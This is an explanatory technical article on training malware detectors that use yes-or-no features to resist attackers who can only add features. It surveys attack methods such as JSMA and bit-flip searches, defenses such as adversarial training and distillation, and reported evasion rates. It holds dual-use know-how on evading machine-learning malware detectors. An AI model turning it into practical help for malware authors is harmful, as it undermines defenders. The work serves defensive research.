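# Training malware detectors on yes-or-no features to resist attackers who can only add features

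## Yes-or-no features and the attacker who can only add

A malware detector is software that decides whether a program is malicious or benign. Many detectors use static analysis, which inspects a program's files without running them. Many also learn from thousands of programs labeled "malware" or "benign". A training procedure adjusts the detector's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers mostly match the labels. Such detectors take little computing power to run on a large scale, but an attacker can often change their answer from "malware" to "benign" by adding harmless-looking material around the malicious code, without changing the code itself.

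*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) traces the trick of adding features to evade a detector to work on spam from more than twenty years ago, when Lowd and Meek showed that a sender could get past a filter by adding "good words" from legitimate email to a message. Researchers call any such change to an input, made after training has finished, an evasion attack. A common defense is adversarial training, in which the trainer makes new evasive versions of the malware against the current model at each step and trains the model on them. Much of the method comes from image recognition, where the attacker changes pixel values by tiny amounts. A detector that uses yes-or-no features needs a different description of what the attacker may do.

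### From a program to a list of bits

A feature extractor checks the file for each property in a list of m properties and records a 1 if the program has it and a 0 if not. The detector receives only the resulting feature vector, x.

Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018) did this for Windows in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*. They gathered 34,995 malicious and 19,696 benign executables and listed every Windows API call that appeared in them. An API call is an operating system function that a program can use, for instance to open a file. The list had 22,761 functions, so each executable became a vector of 22,761 bits. Each bit records only whether a function is present, not how often the program calls it, in what order or with what data, so the detector cannot distinguish two programs with the same set of functions.

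The Android counterpart is the DREBIN feature set, named after the detector that Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014) presented in *Drebin*. An Android app contains compiled code and a manifest, a file that declares the app's components and what it requests. DREBIN takes four groups of text strings from the manifest: hardware components, requested permissions, names of app components, and the system messages (intents) the app responds to. It takes four more from the code: restricted API calls, permissions the code actually uses, suspicious API calls, and network addresses. Each distinct string is one feature, so an app that requests permission to send text messages has a 1 at the position for SEND_SMS.

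Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, counted 545,333 features across 123,453 benign and 5,560 malicious apps. Network addresses account for 310,447 of these features and component names for 218,951, while there are only 3,812 permissions and 315 suspicious API calls. The average app has only 48 features, and the average malicious app 62, so an attacker who can only add features has nearly the whole list to choose from.

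Later detectors mostly use a shorter list of strings. Herzog and colleagues describe a common choice of 10,000 strings, selected using the training data. In their collection of apps from 2021 to 2024, the median app has 199 strings, and such a list includes a median of only 28% of an app's strings, even for apps from the training year. Strings off the list have no bit, so adding them to an app doesn't change the detector's input.

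### Why additions count as safe

An attacker who alters malware must keep it working, whereas one who alters an image must keep it looking the same. Additions to malware meet this condition much more easily than deletions. Adding a Windows function that the program never calls doesn't change what the program does, but deleting one that it does call makes the call fail. Al-Dujaili and colleagues therefore limit the attacker to addition-only attacks, which may change bits from 0 to 1 but never from 1 to 0.

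Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, examined the Android case in more detail. Adding a permission to the manifest doesn't change what the app already does. In the code, the attacker can place new instructions after a return statement, where they never run, or write a method that nothing calls. In their example, an uncalled method containing a web address switches on a network-address feature. Removing features is riskier, because an app without a permission it needs loses the function that depends on it, and a careless edit to an API call can make Android's own integrity checks close the app. They still tested an attacker who removes features from the code, since encryption can hide some strings, but how far removal is possible in practice is disputed.

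"Safe" here means that an addition won't break the malware, not that it will survive inspection. Demontis and colleagues point out that an extractor could ignore code that the app can never reach, which would force the attacker to edit code that does run. Grosse and colleagues added only manifest entries in their attack, because each takes a single extra line. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, object to this attack on similar grounds, because a defender can detect permissions that the app never uses and strip them before the detector runs. The addition-only rule is thus a simplification that excludes some changes a skilled attacker could make and allows some that a careful defender would undo.

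### The allowed set

Write S(x) for the set of all feature vectors that an addition-only attacker can reach from malware with vector x. A vector belongs to S(x) if it keeps every 1 of x:

S(x) = { x′ in {0,1}^m : x′ has a 1 wherever x has a 1 }

With three features and malware at [1,0,0], the first bit must stay and the other two are free, so

S([1,0,0]) = { [1,0,0], [1,1,0], [1,0,1], [1,1,1] }.

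Malware at [0,1,1] has one absent feature, so the attacker can reach only two vectors, [0,1,1] and [1,1,1]. Each absent feature doubles the number of reachable vectors, so the size of S(x) is 2 to the power of the number of absent features. For a Windows program with 100 of the 22,761 functions, that is 2^22,661, a number with 6,822 digits.

Many studies also give the attacker a budget, the maximum number of features the attack may change in one sample. Grosse and colleagues allowed 20, reasoning that an average app with 20 more features still has an unremarkable number of them. A budget makes the set much smaller, but it can still be very large. For the same Windows program, a budget of two leaves about 257 million vectors, and a budget of 20 roughly 5 × 10^68.

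By definition, the vector of all 1s lies in S(x) for every x, so a detector that withstands every addition must classify that vector as malware. If a benign program has all the features of a piece of malware plus a few more, its vector also lies in S(x). The attacker can then copy that vector exactly, and no detector that uses only these bits can catch the altered malware without also flagging the benign program. How often this happens depends on the features and the budget, and it determines the minimum false-alarm rate for a detector that fully resists additions.

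### A detector with five features

The simplest learned detector gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features that are present, and classifies the program as malware if the sum exceeds a threshold. DREBIN's original detector works this way. For example, a detector might have two suspicious features, A and B, with weights +3 and +2, and three benign-looking ones, C, D and E, with weights −1, −1.5 and −2. It adds a constant bias of −1 to every score, and a score above 0 means malware.

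Malware that has A and B and nothing else scores 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. Three features are absent, so S(x) has 2^3 = 8 members:

| Features added | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | malware |
| C | 3 | malware |
| D | 2.5 | malware |
| E | 2 | malware |
| C and D | 1.5 | malware |
| C and E | 1 | malware |
| D and E | 0.5 | malware |
| C, D and E | −0.5 | benign |

The attacker's best two additions, D and E, lower the score to 0.5, and the third lowers it to −0.5. The detector therefore still catches this sample after two additions but misses it after three. If the attacker could also delete features, two changes would be enough, because removing A and adding E lowers the score to −1.

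The worst attack on a linear detector is easy to find exactly. Adding a feature shifts the score by a fixed amount whatever else is present, so the attacker adds the absent features with the most negative weights first. To defend against this, Demontis and colleagues put upper and lower limits on every weight during training, so that no single feature moves the score far and the attacker needs more changes. In the example, a lower limit of −1 on the three benign-looking weights would leave the malware's score at 4 − 3 = 1 after the attacker added all three features.

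This shortcut doesn't work for a neural network, because the effect of adding D can depend on whether E is present. An attacker would have to examine a set of the size computed above to be certain of finding the worst vector.

### Training against the worst addition

The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the detector is on one example x, where θ is all the detector's parameters and y is the true label, 1 for malware and 0 for benign. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability that the detector assigns to the true label. It is near 0 when the detector is confident and right, and ln 2, about 0.69, when the detector gives both labels equal probability. Ordinary training looks for the θ with the lowest average loss over the unmodified training examples.

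Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, changed what the average runs over. Working on images, they replaced the loss on each example with the highest loss that any allowed change to that example could produce, and then minimized the average of those. The problem has an inner maximization, which is the attacker's task, inside an outer minimization, which is the trainer's. Al-Dujaili and colleagues carried it over to malware with S(x) as the set of allowed changes. For a batch of s programs, the first r of them malware, the objective is

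min over θ of (1/s) × [ sum over malware i = 1…r of max over x′ in S(x_i) of L(θ, x′, 1) + sum over benign i = r+1…s of L(θ, x_i, 0) ].

Training considers worst-case changes only to malware, not to benign programs. Grosse and colleagues had already explained that the person who alters a program is its author, and an honest author gains nothing from having an app flagged as malware. Al-Dujaili and colleagues mention one exception but don't address it, which is that an attacker might craft odd benign programs and slip them into the training data to weaken the next version of the detector.

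The objective is attractive because a low value provides a guarantee. If the highest loss over S(x) is below ln 2, the detector classifies every vector in S(x) correctly, so no addition-only attack on that sample can succeed, including attacks not yet invented. Training on a fixed collection of known attacks doesn't provide this guarantee.

Suppose the five-feature detector computes the probability of malware as 1/(1 + e^(−score)) and trains with a step size of 0.1. The unaltered malware has a loss of 0.02, so an ordinary training step raises the weights of A and B and the bias by only 0.002 each. The worst vector, with all five features on, has a loss of 0.97. A step on that vector raises all five weights and the bias by 0.062 each, which lifts its score from −0.5 to about −0.13, and a second step lifts it above 0. Adding C, D and E to malware then lowers its score by less than before. Benign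 files in the same batch limit how far the weights of C, D and E rise, because many of these files depend on those features for their low scores and their loss rises as the weights approach zero.

### What an exact worst case would give, and what a search gives

In the outer step, the trainer wants to know which small change in θ lowers the worst loss, but changing θ may also change which vector is worst. Danskin's theorem (1967) resolves this when the loss varies smoothly with θ and a single vector x* attains the maximum over S(x). The gradient of the worst loss with respect to θ then equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at x*, with x* held fixed. So the trainer can find the worst vector, freeze it, and take a normal training step on it. The theorem itself still applies to yes-or-no features, because it requires smoothness in θ but not in x, and a finite set such as S(x) satisfies its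 condition on the allowed set.

When several vectors tie for the worst loss, a training step on one of them can raise the worst loss. Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from the theorem, that a step on any one of the worst cases lowers the worst loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, disproved this with a counterexample in which the step raises the worst loss at any learning rate. As a simpler example, suppose a model has one parameter θ, currently 0, and two allowed vectors have losses 1 + θ and 1 − θ. Both are worst cases. A step on the first lowers θ, which raises the loss on the second and therefore the worst loss. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) makes the same point about text models. Reducing a model's sensitivity to one adversarial example need not reduce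 its sensitivity to the others, and the right direction depends on all the worst cases.

For a neural network with thousands of features, the more serious problem is that nobody can compute x*. Trainers instead use an inner maximizer, which follows the loss gradient to search a small part of S(x). As *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes, Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply when the search is inexact, though this kind of training tends to work in practice. The guarantee is also lost, because the loss a search finds is only a lower bound on the worst loss. A low training loss may therefore mean that the detector is strong or that the search is weak. In the five-feature example, a search that stopped after adding D and E would end at a score of 0.5, and the trainer would wrongly conclude that the malware could not evade detection.

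Mądry and colleagues partly answered this by pointing out that a search result is at least the worst case within some smaller region around it, so the theorem, where it holds, applies to an attacker confined to that region. They also had evidence that the inexactness does little harm for images. When they started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. That is decent evidence about pixels, which vary continuously, but we can infer little from it about vectors of bits. Al-Dujaili and colleagues listed the shape of the loss over malware vectors among their open questions. The case for adversarial training of such detectors therefore has to come from measured attacks.

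### Describing an attack and scoring a detector

Measured resistance means little unless we know what the attacker knew. A white-box attacker uses the detector's parameters, typically to compute gradients. A black-box attacker sees only the detector's outputs, or nothing at all. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, instead defines white-box attacks as those made with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and calls everything between the two extremes gray-box. Gray-box attacks matter for malware. One attacker in the study by Demontis and colleagues knows the feature list and has a sample of programs but has never seen the detector. This attacker adds the features that are more common in benign apps than in malware. White-box tests are less realistic, but they are useful because they approximate the worst case.

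A feature-space attack edits the feature vector, while a problem-space attack edits the program itself. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) notes that the first is far easier because it only changes numbers. But a feature vector can't be run, and there may be no working program that matches the edited one. Pierazzi and colleagues set out what a problem-space attack has to specify: which edits are available, how the attacker checks that the program still behaves as before, whether the result looks plausible to a human analyst, and whether it survives cleaning steps such as the removal of dead code. An attacker who copies in benign code to gain one feature also usually adds several others as a side effect, and some of those may make the program look more suspicious.

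Herzog and colleagues treat feature-space results as a theoretical upper bound on what an attacker can do. The bound holds only if the feature-space test allows every feature change that a real edit can cause. A test with a budget of 20 features does not cover an attacker who transplants code and switches on 50 at once.

The main score for an attack is the evasion rate, the share of malware samples that the detector classifies as benign. Studies differ on which samples they include. Al-Dujaili and colleagues count all malware, so their ordinarily trained network has an evasion rate of 8.1% before any attack, which is its false-negative rate (the share of unaltered malware it misses). Grosse and colleagues count only samples that the detector caught before the attack. For example, if a detector misses 8 of 100 samples and an attack gets half of the other 92 through, the evasion rate is 54%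 by the first method and 50% by the second.

A detector that flagged every program would have an evasion rate of zero, so resistance needs to be judged alongside clean performance, which is how well the detector does on programs that nobody has altered to evade it. The false-positive rate is the share of benign programs that the detector calls malware. Small differences in this rate matter because most programs are benign. Arp and colleagues reported that DREBIN caught 94% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1%, which they described as one false alarm per 100 installed apps.

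The F1 score combines both kinds of error in one number. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged programs that really are malware) and recall (the share of malware that the detector flags), which works out as

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of malware samples caught, FP the number of benign programs flagged and FN the number of malware samples missed. Unlike the false-positive rate, F1 depends on the mix of programs in the test. A detector that catches 90% of malware and flags 1% of benign programs has an F1 of about 0.94 when half the test programs are malware, as in the test set of Al-Dujaili and colleagues, and about 0.90 when a tenth are, which is close to the mix that Herzog and colleagues used.

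## Retraining Android detectors on the most influential added features

In 2016 Grosse and colleagues wanted to attack a neural network that detects malware from static features. They knew of no mature, publicly available one, so they trained their own on the DREBIN apps. It takes all 545,333 bits as input and has two hidden layers of 200 units each. Each hidden unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and 0 otherwise. The network outputs the probabilities that the app is benign and that it is malware, and the higher one determines the classification.

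Malware makes up only 4.3% of the DREBIN apps, so the team trained this network at malware ratios from 0.1 to 0.5, where the malware ratio is the share of malware in each training batch. Networks trained at higher ratios generally missed less malware but flagged more benign apps.

### How the attack picks features

The attack adapts a method that Papernot and colleagues had designed for images, usually called JSMA (Jacobian-based saliency map approach). A saliency map ranks the inputs by how strongly each one pushes the network toward the answer the attacker wants. For malware, the attack works as follows:

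1. Compute the gradient of the benign probability for every bit, meaning how fast that probability would rise if the bit's value rose slightly above its present level.
2. Among the absent features that the attacker may add, find the one with the largest gradient. If that gradient isn't positive, give up.
3. Switch that feature on.
4. Stop if the network now calls the app benign or if the attack has added 20 features. Otherwise return to step 1.

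The restriction to manifest entries leaves about 234,000 features to choose from. Al-Dujaili and colleagues later used the same attack to test Windows detectors.

In the five-feature detector from the previous section, the unaltered malware has a benign probability of 0.018, and the gradients for C, D and E are 0.018, 0.026 and 0.035. The attack therefore adds E first, which is the right choice. But the benign probability rises to 0.119 rather than the 0.053 implied by the gradient, because the gradient describes a tiny increase while the bit jumps from 0 to 1. In a neural network, unlike a linear detector, this error can change the ranking of the features, and a search that adds one feature at a time can also miss two features that only help together.

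### Evasion before any defense

The evasion rates below count only malware that the network detected before the attack.

| Malware ratio | Malware missed before the attack | False-positive rate | Evasion rate | Average features added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17.2% | 0.3% | 78.3% | 11.0 |
| 0.2 | 8.7% | 1.3% | 63.5% | 13.4 |
| 0.3 | 9.7% | 1.3% | 63.1% | 14.5 |
| 0.4 | 8.1% | 3.2% | 64.0% | 14.8 |
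| 0.5 | 6.4% | 4.0% | 69.4% | 13.5 |

If we include the malware that the networks already missed, between 67% and 82% of all samples got through. Networks of other shapes had evasion rates from 35% to 84%, with no clear pattern. For a network with 10 units in each of its two layers, the evasion rate rose from 56% at a ratio of 0.4 to 84% at 0.5, so a modest change in training could shift the rate by almost 30 points.

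These rates also understate how weak such a network is. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) reports that, with no limit on the number of changes, nearly every attack tested evaded an undefended network on DREBIN features 100% of the time.

Grosse's team reported in a 2017 conference paper that the attack used only 89 different manifest entries. Against the network trained at a ratio of 0.3, it added one common intent category to 86% of the malware samples. Against the networks trained at 0.4 and 0.5, it most often added the permission to change audio settings, to 83% and 87% of samples respectively.

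### One extra round of training

Grosse and colleagues attacked networks trained with malware ratios of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 to produce 20, 100 or 250 evasive samples for each. They labeled these samples as malware, mixed them with benign apps at the network's malware ratio, and trained the network on this mix for one more epoch (one pass over the data). Then they attacked the retrained network from scratch.

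At ratios of 0.3 and 0.4, retraining on 20 or 100 samples lowered the evasion rate. For example, 100 samples lowered it from 73% to 67% at a ratio of 0.3. But retraining on 250 samples raised the rate to as much as 79% at both ratios. At a ratio of 0.5, the two smaller batches made little difference, and 250 samples lowered the rate from 69% to 68%.

The team concluded that simple retraining improves resistance, but I would not rely much on these numbers.

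The starting figure of 73% is in doubt, because the same paper also gives the undefended network's evasion rate at a ratio of 0.3 as 63.1% and doesn't explain the difference. If 63.1% is right, retraining on 100 samples made that network easier to evade. Changes of one to six points are also small compared with the differences between the undefended networks. *Comprehensive Survey on Adversarial Examples in Cybersecurity* (2024) still cites the fall from 73% to 67% as evidence that adversarial training works.

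### Why a fixed batch can fail or backfire

Retraining used only about 333 programs in a single pass, since a ratio of 0.3 pairs 100 evasive samples with about 233 benign apps. The evasive samples also resembled one another because the attack kept adding the same few manifest entries. Retraining can stop the network from relying on those entries, but the next attack computes new gradients and can add others. If the five-feature detector had a sixth benign-looking feature that the attack hadn't added, a training step on the evasive vector wouldn't change that feature's weight, and the attacker could add it next.

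This explains a lack of progress but not a rise to 79%. In 2017, the team attributed the rise to the network overfitting to one style of alteration when trained on too many evasive samples. A possible mechanism, which they didn't test, is that many benign apps in the batch also have the entries that the network is learning to associate with malware. To keep classifying those apps as benign, the network would have to rely more on their other features, which an attacker could then add.

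A follow-up experiment gives clearer evidence that a network can learn to recognize old evasive samples without becoming resistant to new ones. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) used the same two-layer design on 955 DREBIN features and let the attacker change any of them. JSMA fooled the network on 99.991% of samples by changing an average of 2.3 features. They then trained a new network on batches in which a third of the samples were evasive ones made against the first network and labeled as a separate class, "outlier".

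Only 0.8% of JSMA samples made against the original network fooled the new one. When the team ran JSMA directly on the new network, they found no gain in robustness, although the attack needed slightly more changes, 5.8 on average. A test that only reused samples from the old network would have made the defense look almost perfect.

The same team also tried a cruder search, which needed 6.6 changes on average to fool the network before retraining. After the network trained on samples from that search, the search could no longer fool it, even with 90 changes. Training can therefore stop a weak attack, but a better search might still succeed.

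Grosse and colleagues recognized in 2016 that one round of retraining was not ideal, and suggested repeating the process with new samples made against each retrained network. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes retraining from adversarial training and treats retraining as the simpler defense. In its Android experiments with adversarial training, the ratio of evasive to clean samples controlled the balance between robustness and accuracy. That fits the erratic effect of batch size in the 2016 experiments, though it doesn't explain the direction of each change.

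### Distillation and shorter feature lists

The team also tested defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues had proposed for image classifiers. It trains a second network of the same shape on the first network's probabilities instead of on the labels "malware" and "benign". Both networks divide their final scores by a number T, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities:

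probability of class i = e^(z_i/T) / (e^(z_0/T) + e^(z_1/T)),

where z_0 and z_1 are the scores for benign and malware. A high temperature makes the probabilities less extreme. An app that gets a 98% probability of malware at T = 1 gets about 60% at T = 10, the value the team used. The hope is that these softer labels teach the second network a smoother function, which small changes to the input affect less.

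Distillation lowered the evasion rate much more than retraining did, from 64% to 38.5% at a ratio of 0.4. But the distilled networks missed much more unaltered malware, and the evasion rate doesn't include those extra misses. At a ratio of 0.5, their false-positive rate also rose from 4% to 6.4%.

Part of the improvement may also come from a weakness in the attack. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) tested the defense on images of handwritten digits. Training at a high temperature makes the network's internal scores much larger, so when it runs at the normal temperature, its probabilities are very close to 0 or 1 and their gradients almost vanish. After a small correction for this scaling, the saliency attack worked again, and the distilled network was no more secure than an ordinary one. The Android attack could have the same problem, since it stops when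 it finds no positive gradient, and a computer may round a tiny gradient to zero. Grosse and colleagues didn't test a corrected version.

Attempts to shorten the feature list mostly made evasion easier. A network trained only on manifest features had an evasion rate of up to 99%, compared with about 62% for the regular network. With fewer features, each one has more influence on the classification, and the attacker could add any of the manifest features.

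### Two comparisons from 2019

Huang, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Malware Evasion Attack and Defense*, tested four defenses on a detector from the security company McAfee. The detector's inputs are counts of 491 Windows API calls, scaled to between 0 and 1, so the results only partly apply to yes-or-no features. A white-box JSMA attack that added 12 features cut the detection rate to 9.9%.

For the defense tests, the team made altered malware with a substitute network of their own. The undefended detector caught 30.4% of it. After they added some of these samples to the training data, it caught 93.1%, and the false-positive rate fell from 3.6% to 0.5%. The other defenses had a much higher price:

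- Distillation caught 57.7% of the altered malware, but flagged 57.2% of clean files.
- Feature squeezing, which compares the detector's answers before and after simplifying the input, caught 55.4% and flagged 41.4%.
- Reducing the input to 19 combined features caught 91.3% and flagged 32.6%.

Huang and colleagues generated their training and test samples with the same attack on the same substitute network, and they don't report a new attack on the retrained detector. Their 93.1% result, which looks far better than anything Grosse and colleagues achieved by retraining, therefore resembles the 0.8% result in the follow-up experiment, where the network recognized old samples but a new attack still succeeded.

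In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, Podschwadt and Takabi (2019) attacked the defended networks directly. They compared twelve attacks and four defenses, using a network with four hidden layers and two Android datasets. One was DREBIN, cut to 500 features. The other had 398 apps, half of them malware, and 330 permission features. With up to 25 added features, JSMA got only 33% of the DREBIN malware past the undefended network, but all of the malware in the small dataset. Podschwadt and Takabi suggest that selecting features left the attack fewer features to exploit. Grosse and colleagues found the opposite with their manifest-only list.

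The adversarial training followed the method of Al-Dujaili and colleagues and used the dFGSM attack, which moves all bits along the gradient at once and then rounds them to 0s and 1s. The other defenses were distillation, an ensemble of three differently shaped networks, and random feature nullification, which switches off a random set of features during both training and use. The table gives evasion rates over all malware, including samples that the detectors missed without any attack. MalGAN is an attack in which a second neural network learns to produce evasive vectors.

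| Attack | No defense | Distillation | Random nullification | Ensemble | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 12.0% | 85.6% | 8.7% | 2.7% |
| JSMA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 27.5% |
| dFGSM | 100% | 100% | 13.7% | 100% | 7.8% |
| MalGAN | 77.1% | 95.8% | 100% | 12.5% | 62.5% |

Adversarial training was the only defense that helped against JSMA, an attack not used in the training. It worked better against dFGSM, which was used in the training, and much worse against MalGAN. Distillation gave no protection here, and with the 500 DREBIN features the distilled network flagged every benign app as malware.

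The comparison seems to use the small dataset, since the undefended figures match. A quarter of that dataset's 398 apps went into the test set, including about 50 malware samples, so one sample changes a rate by about two percentage points. The fall from 100% to 27.5% is too large to be explained by the small test set. But Podschwadt and Takabi give no false-positive rate for the adversarially trained network, so it may be more resistant partly because it labels more apps as malware, including harmless ones.

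## Rounding and bit-flip search inside the training loop

Al-Dujaili and colleagues used adversarial training from the start, whereas Grosse and colleagues retrained a finished network once. Al-Dujaili's group named their framework SLEIPNIR, after Odin's horse in Norse myth, because it treats training as a saddle-point problem, which is a minimization with a maximization inside it.

### The training loop

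The framework works with any inner maximizer. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of 16 files, half of them malware.
2. For each malware vector x, run the inner maximizer against the current network to look for a vector in S(x) with a higher loss.
3. Replace x with the vector found, and leave the benign vectors unchanged.
4. Adjust the network's parameters to lower the average loss on the new batch.

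If the search finds no vector with a higher loss than x, it returns x itself, so the network trains on unaltered malware only when the search fails. With 50 search steps for each of the eight malware vectors, a batch requires about 26 times as many gradient computations as it would in ordinary training.

The team compared four inner maximizers. Two let features take fractional values and round them at the end, and the other two flip whole bits.

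### Fractional steps, then rounding

The first two searches adapt the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues designed for images. FGSM changes every pixel by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. A bit has no room for small changes, so the malware version works on a vector z whose entries may lie anywhere between 0 and 1. It starts at z = x and repeats the following update k times for every feature j:

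z_j ← clip( z_j + ε × sgn(∂L/∂z_j) )

Here ∂L/∂z_j is how fast the loss rises as z_j rises, sgn is the sign of that number (+1, 0 or −1), and clip moves anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. The search then converts z to bits:

x̄_j = [z_j > α] OR x_j

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. dFGSM (d for deterministic) uses the same threshold α for every feature. The team's released code, ALFA-group's *robust-adv-malware-detection* (2018), sets it to 0.5. rFGSM draws a separate random threshold between 0 and 1 for each feature, so a feature at 0.3 becomes 1 with 30% probability. Both searches return whichever of x̄ and x has the higher loss.

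The OR enforces the addition-only rule. It gives 1 if either input is 1, so every feature the malware started with is on at the end, even if the search turned it off. A feature the malware lacked keeps its rounded value. The result therefore always lies in S(x).

But the OR acts only once, after the last step. Until then, the search can also lower the malware's own features from 1 toward 0 if that raises the loss. It may therefore choose additions that suit a program missing some of its suspicious features, which the OR then restores. This can lead the search to the wrong additions for a neural network, but not for a linear detector, where the effect of adding a feature doesn't depend on which others are present.

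The team used 50 steps of 0.02, so a feature that the gradient pushes upward every time goes from 0 to 1. They wanted the steps to be small enough to follow the gradient and numerous enough that rounding wouldn't cancel the changes. With a threshold of 0.5, an absent feature needs at least 26 upward steps to be switched on. If the gradient keeps changing sign, the feature stays near 0 and dFGSM rounds it back to 0. rFGSM rounds randomly, so if 10,000 absent features end at 0.02, it switches on about 200 of them.

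Rounding can discard much of what a search finds. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tried both kinds of rounding on an image attack that tends to make many small fractional changes, and the better one got 49% of malware past an undefended Android network. They then got 100% past it by converting the same fractional results differently, switching features one at a time, largest change first, until the network's classification changed.

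### Flipping whole bits

The other two searches never leave the set of real feature vectors. Write u for the current vector, which starts at x. Bit gradient ascent (BGA) updates every feature at once:

u_j ← ( u_j XOR [ (1 − 2u_j) × ∂L/∂u_j ≥ ‖∇L‖ / √m ] ) OR x_j

The XOR flips the bit when the bracket equals 1. The factor 1 − 2u_j is +1 for an absent feature and −1 for a present one, so multiplying it by the partial derivative estimates how much the loss would rise if the search flipped that bit. Dividing the gradient's length, ‖∇L‖, by √m gives the root mean square of the m partial derivatives, which is a measure of their average size. BGA flips every bit whose estimated effect is at least this large.

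Bit coordinate ascent (BCA) flips only the bit with the largest estimated effect:

j* = the j with the largest (1 − 2u_j) × ∂L/∂u_j

u_j ← ( u_j XOR [j = j*] ) OR x_j

Both searches apply the OR at every step and return the highest-loss vector they visited. They can undo an earlier addition if it no longer helps, but they can't remove a feature of the original malware.

BCA changes one bit per step, so 50 steps add at most 50 features. The released code makes 49 changes because its first pass only evaluates the starting vector. The other three searches have no such cap and could in principle add every absent feature, of which there are more than 22,000.

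### One step by hand

Suppose there are four features, the malware is x = (1, 0, 0, 0), and the loss gradient there is (0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.9).

The gradient's length is √(0.01 + 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.81) ≈ 1.10, and √m is 2, so the BGA threshold is about 0.55. Bits 2 and 4 exceed it, and BGA moves to (1, 1, 0, 1). BCA flips only bit 4, which has the largest derivative, and moves to (1, 0, 0, 1). dFGSM uses only the derivatives' signs, so it raises bits 2, 3 and 4 by 0.02 each, while bit 1 is already at its maximum. If the signs stay the same for all 50 steps, dFGSM ends at (1, 1, 1, 1). It raises bit 3, with a derivative of 0.2, as much as bit 4, with 0.9, so it tends to add many features.

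In this example the malware's own feature has a small positive derivative. Usually a suspicious feature has a large negative one, and then the two flipping searches can get stuck. In the five-feature detector from the first section, the loss gradient is proportional to the weights of A to E with their signs reversed, (−3, −2, 1, 1.5, 2). For malware that has A and B, the searches do the following:

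- dFGSM pushes C, D and E up to 1, which is the true worst vector.
- BCA finds that flipping A would raise the loss most and switches A off. The OR immediately switches it back on. The vector hasn't changed, so BCA makes the same choice at the next step and at every step after that.
- BGA computes a gradient length of 4.5 and a threshold of 4.5/√5 ≈ 2.01, just above the 2 for E. The only bit it flips is A, which the OR restores, so it doesn't move either.

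Someone training with BCA or BGA here would see a worst loss of 0.02 and conclude that the malware couldn't evade detection, although adding three features is enough. A long feature list reduces this problem for BGA, but not for BCA, because BGA's threshold shrinks as m grows. With 22,761 features, a derivative only has to reach 1/151 of the gradient's length.

### The 2018 experiment

Al-Dujaili and colleagues used 19,000 malicious and 19,000 benign Windows files. They counted a file as benign if none of the antivirus engines on the scanning service VirusTotal flagged it, and as malicious if more than half did. This leaves out files that some engines flagged but no more than half did, which are probably the hardest to classify. They trained on 60% of the files, used 20% to choose the final version of each network, and tested on the remaining 3,800 malicious and 3,800 benign files.

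Each network had three hidden layers of 300 units and trained for 150 epochs. The team trained one network on unaltered files, four with a different inner maximizer each, and a sixth with a version of the attack by Grosse and colleagues, which also adds one feature per step for 50 steps. They then ran all five attacks anew against each network. The table gives evasion rates over all test malware, including samples that a network missed without any attack.

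| Trained with | No attack | dFGSM | rFGSM | BGA | BCA | Grosse attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered files | 8.1% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 41.7% | 99.7% |
| dFGSM | 6.4% | 6.4% | 21.1% | 7.3% | 27.4% | 99.2% |
| rFGSM | 5.7% | 7.0% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 6.8% | 35.0% |
| BGA | 7.6% | 39.6% | 17.8% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 68.4% |
| BCA | 7.6% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 91.8% | 7.9% | 98.6% |
| Grosse attack | 14.0% | 69.3% | 69.3% | 37.5% | 14.1% | 15.6% |

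Without a defense, four of the five attacks got all but about a dozen of the 3,800 malware samples through.

Every network resisted the attack it was trained on. The dFGSM and BGA networks didn't lose even one extra percentage point to their own attacks. Testing each network only against its training attack would have made all five defenses look successful, even though dFGSM evaded the BCA-trained network 99.5% of the time.

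Changing only the rounding raised the evasion rate against the dFGSM network from 6.4% to 21.1%, and the Grosse attack, which adds at most 50 features, got 99.2% of the malware past it. So a network can withstand a search that may add thousands of features and still fail against a few dozen well-chosen ones. The dFGSM network probably fails because its training vectors have many features switched on, which teaches it little about vectors closer to the original malware. Random rounding switches on varied subsets of features, so it may cover more of the vectors in between.

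rFGSM training was clearly the best of the five. It kept the evasion rate at 7.0% or below against all four inner maximizers, at the price of a false-positive rate of 11.8% instead of 8.2%. But the Grosse attack still got 35.0% of the malware past it, or 31% of the samples that the network had caught before the attack. The four maximizers had therefore missed an evasive vector for more than a quarter of the malware.

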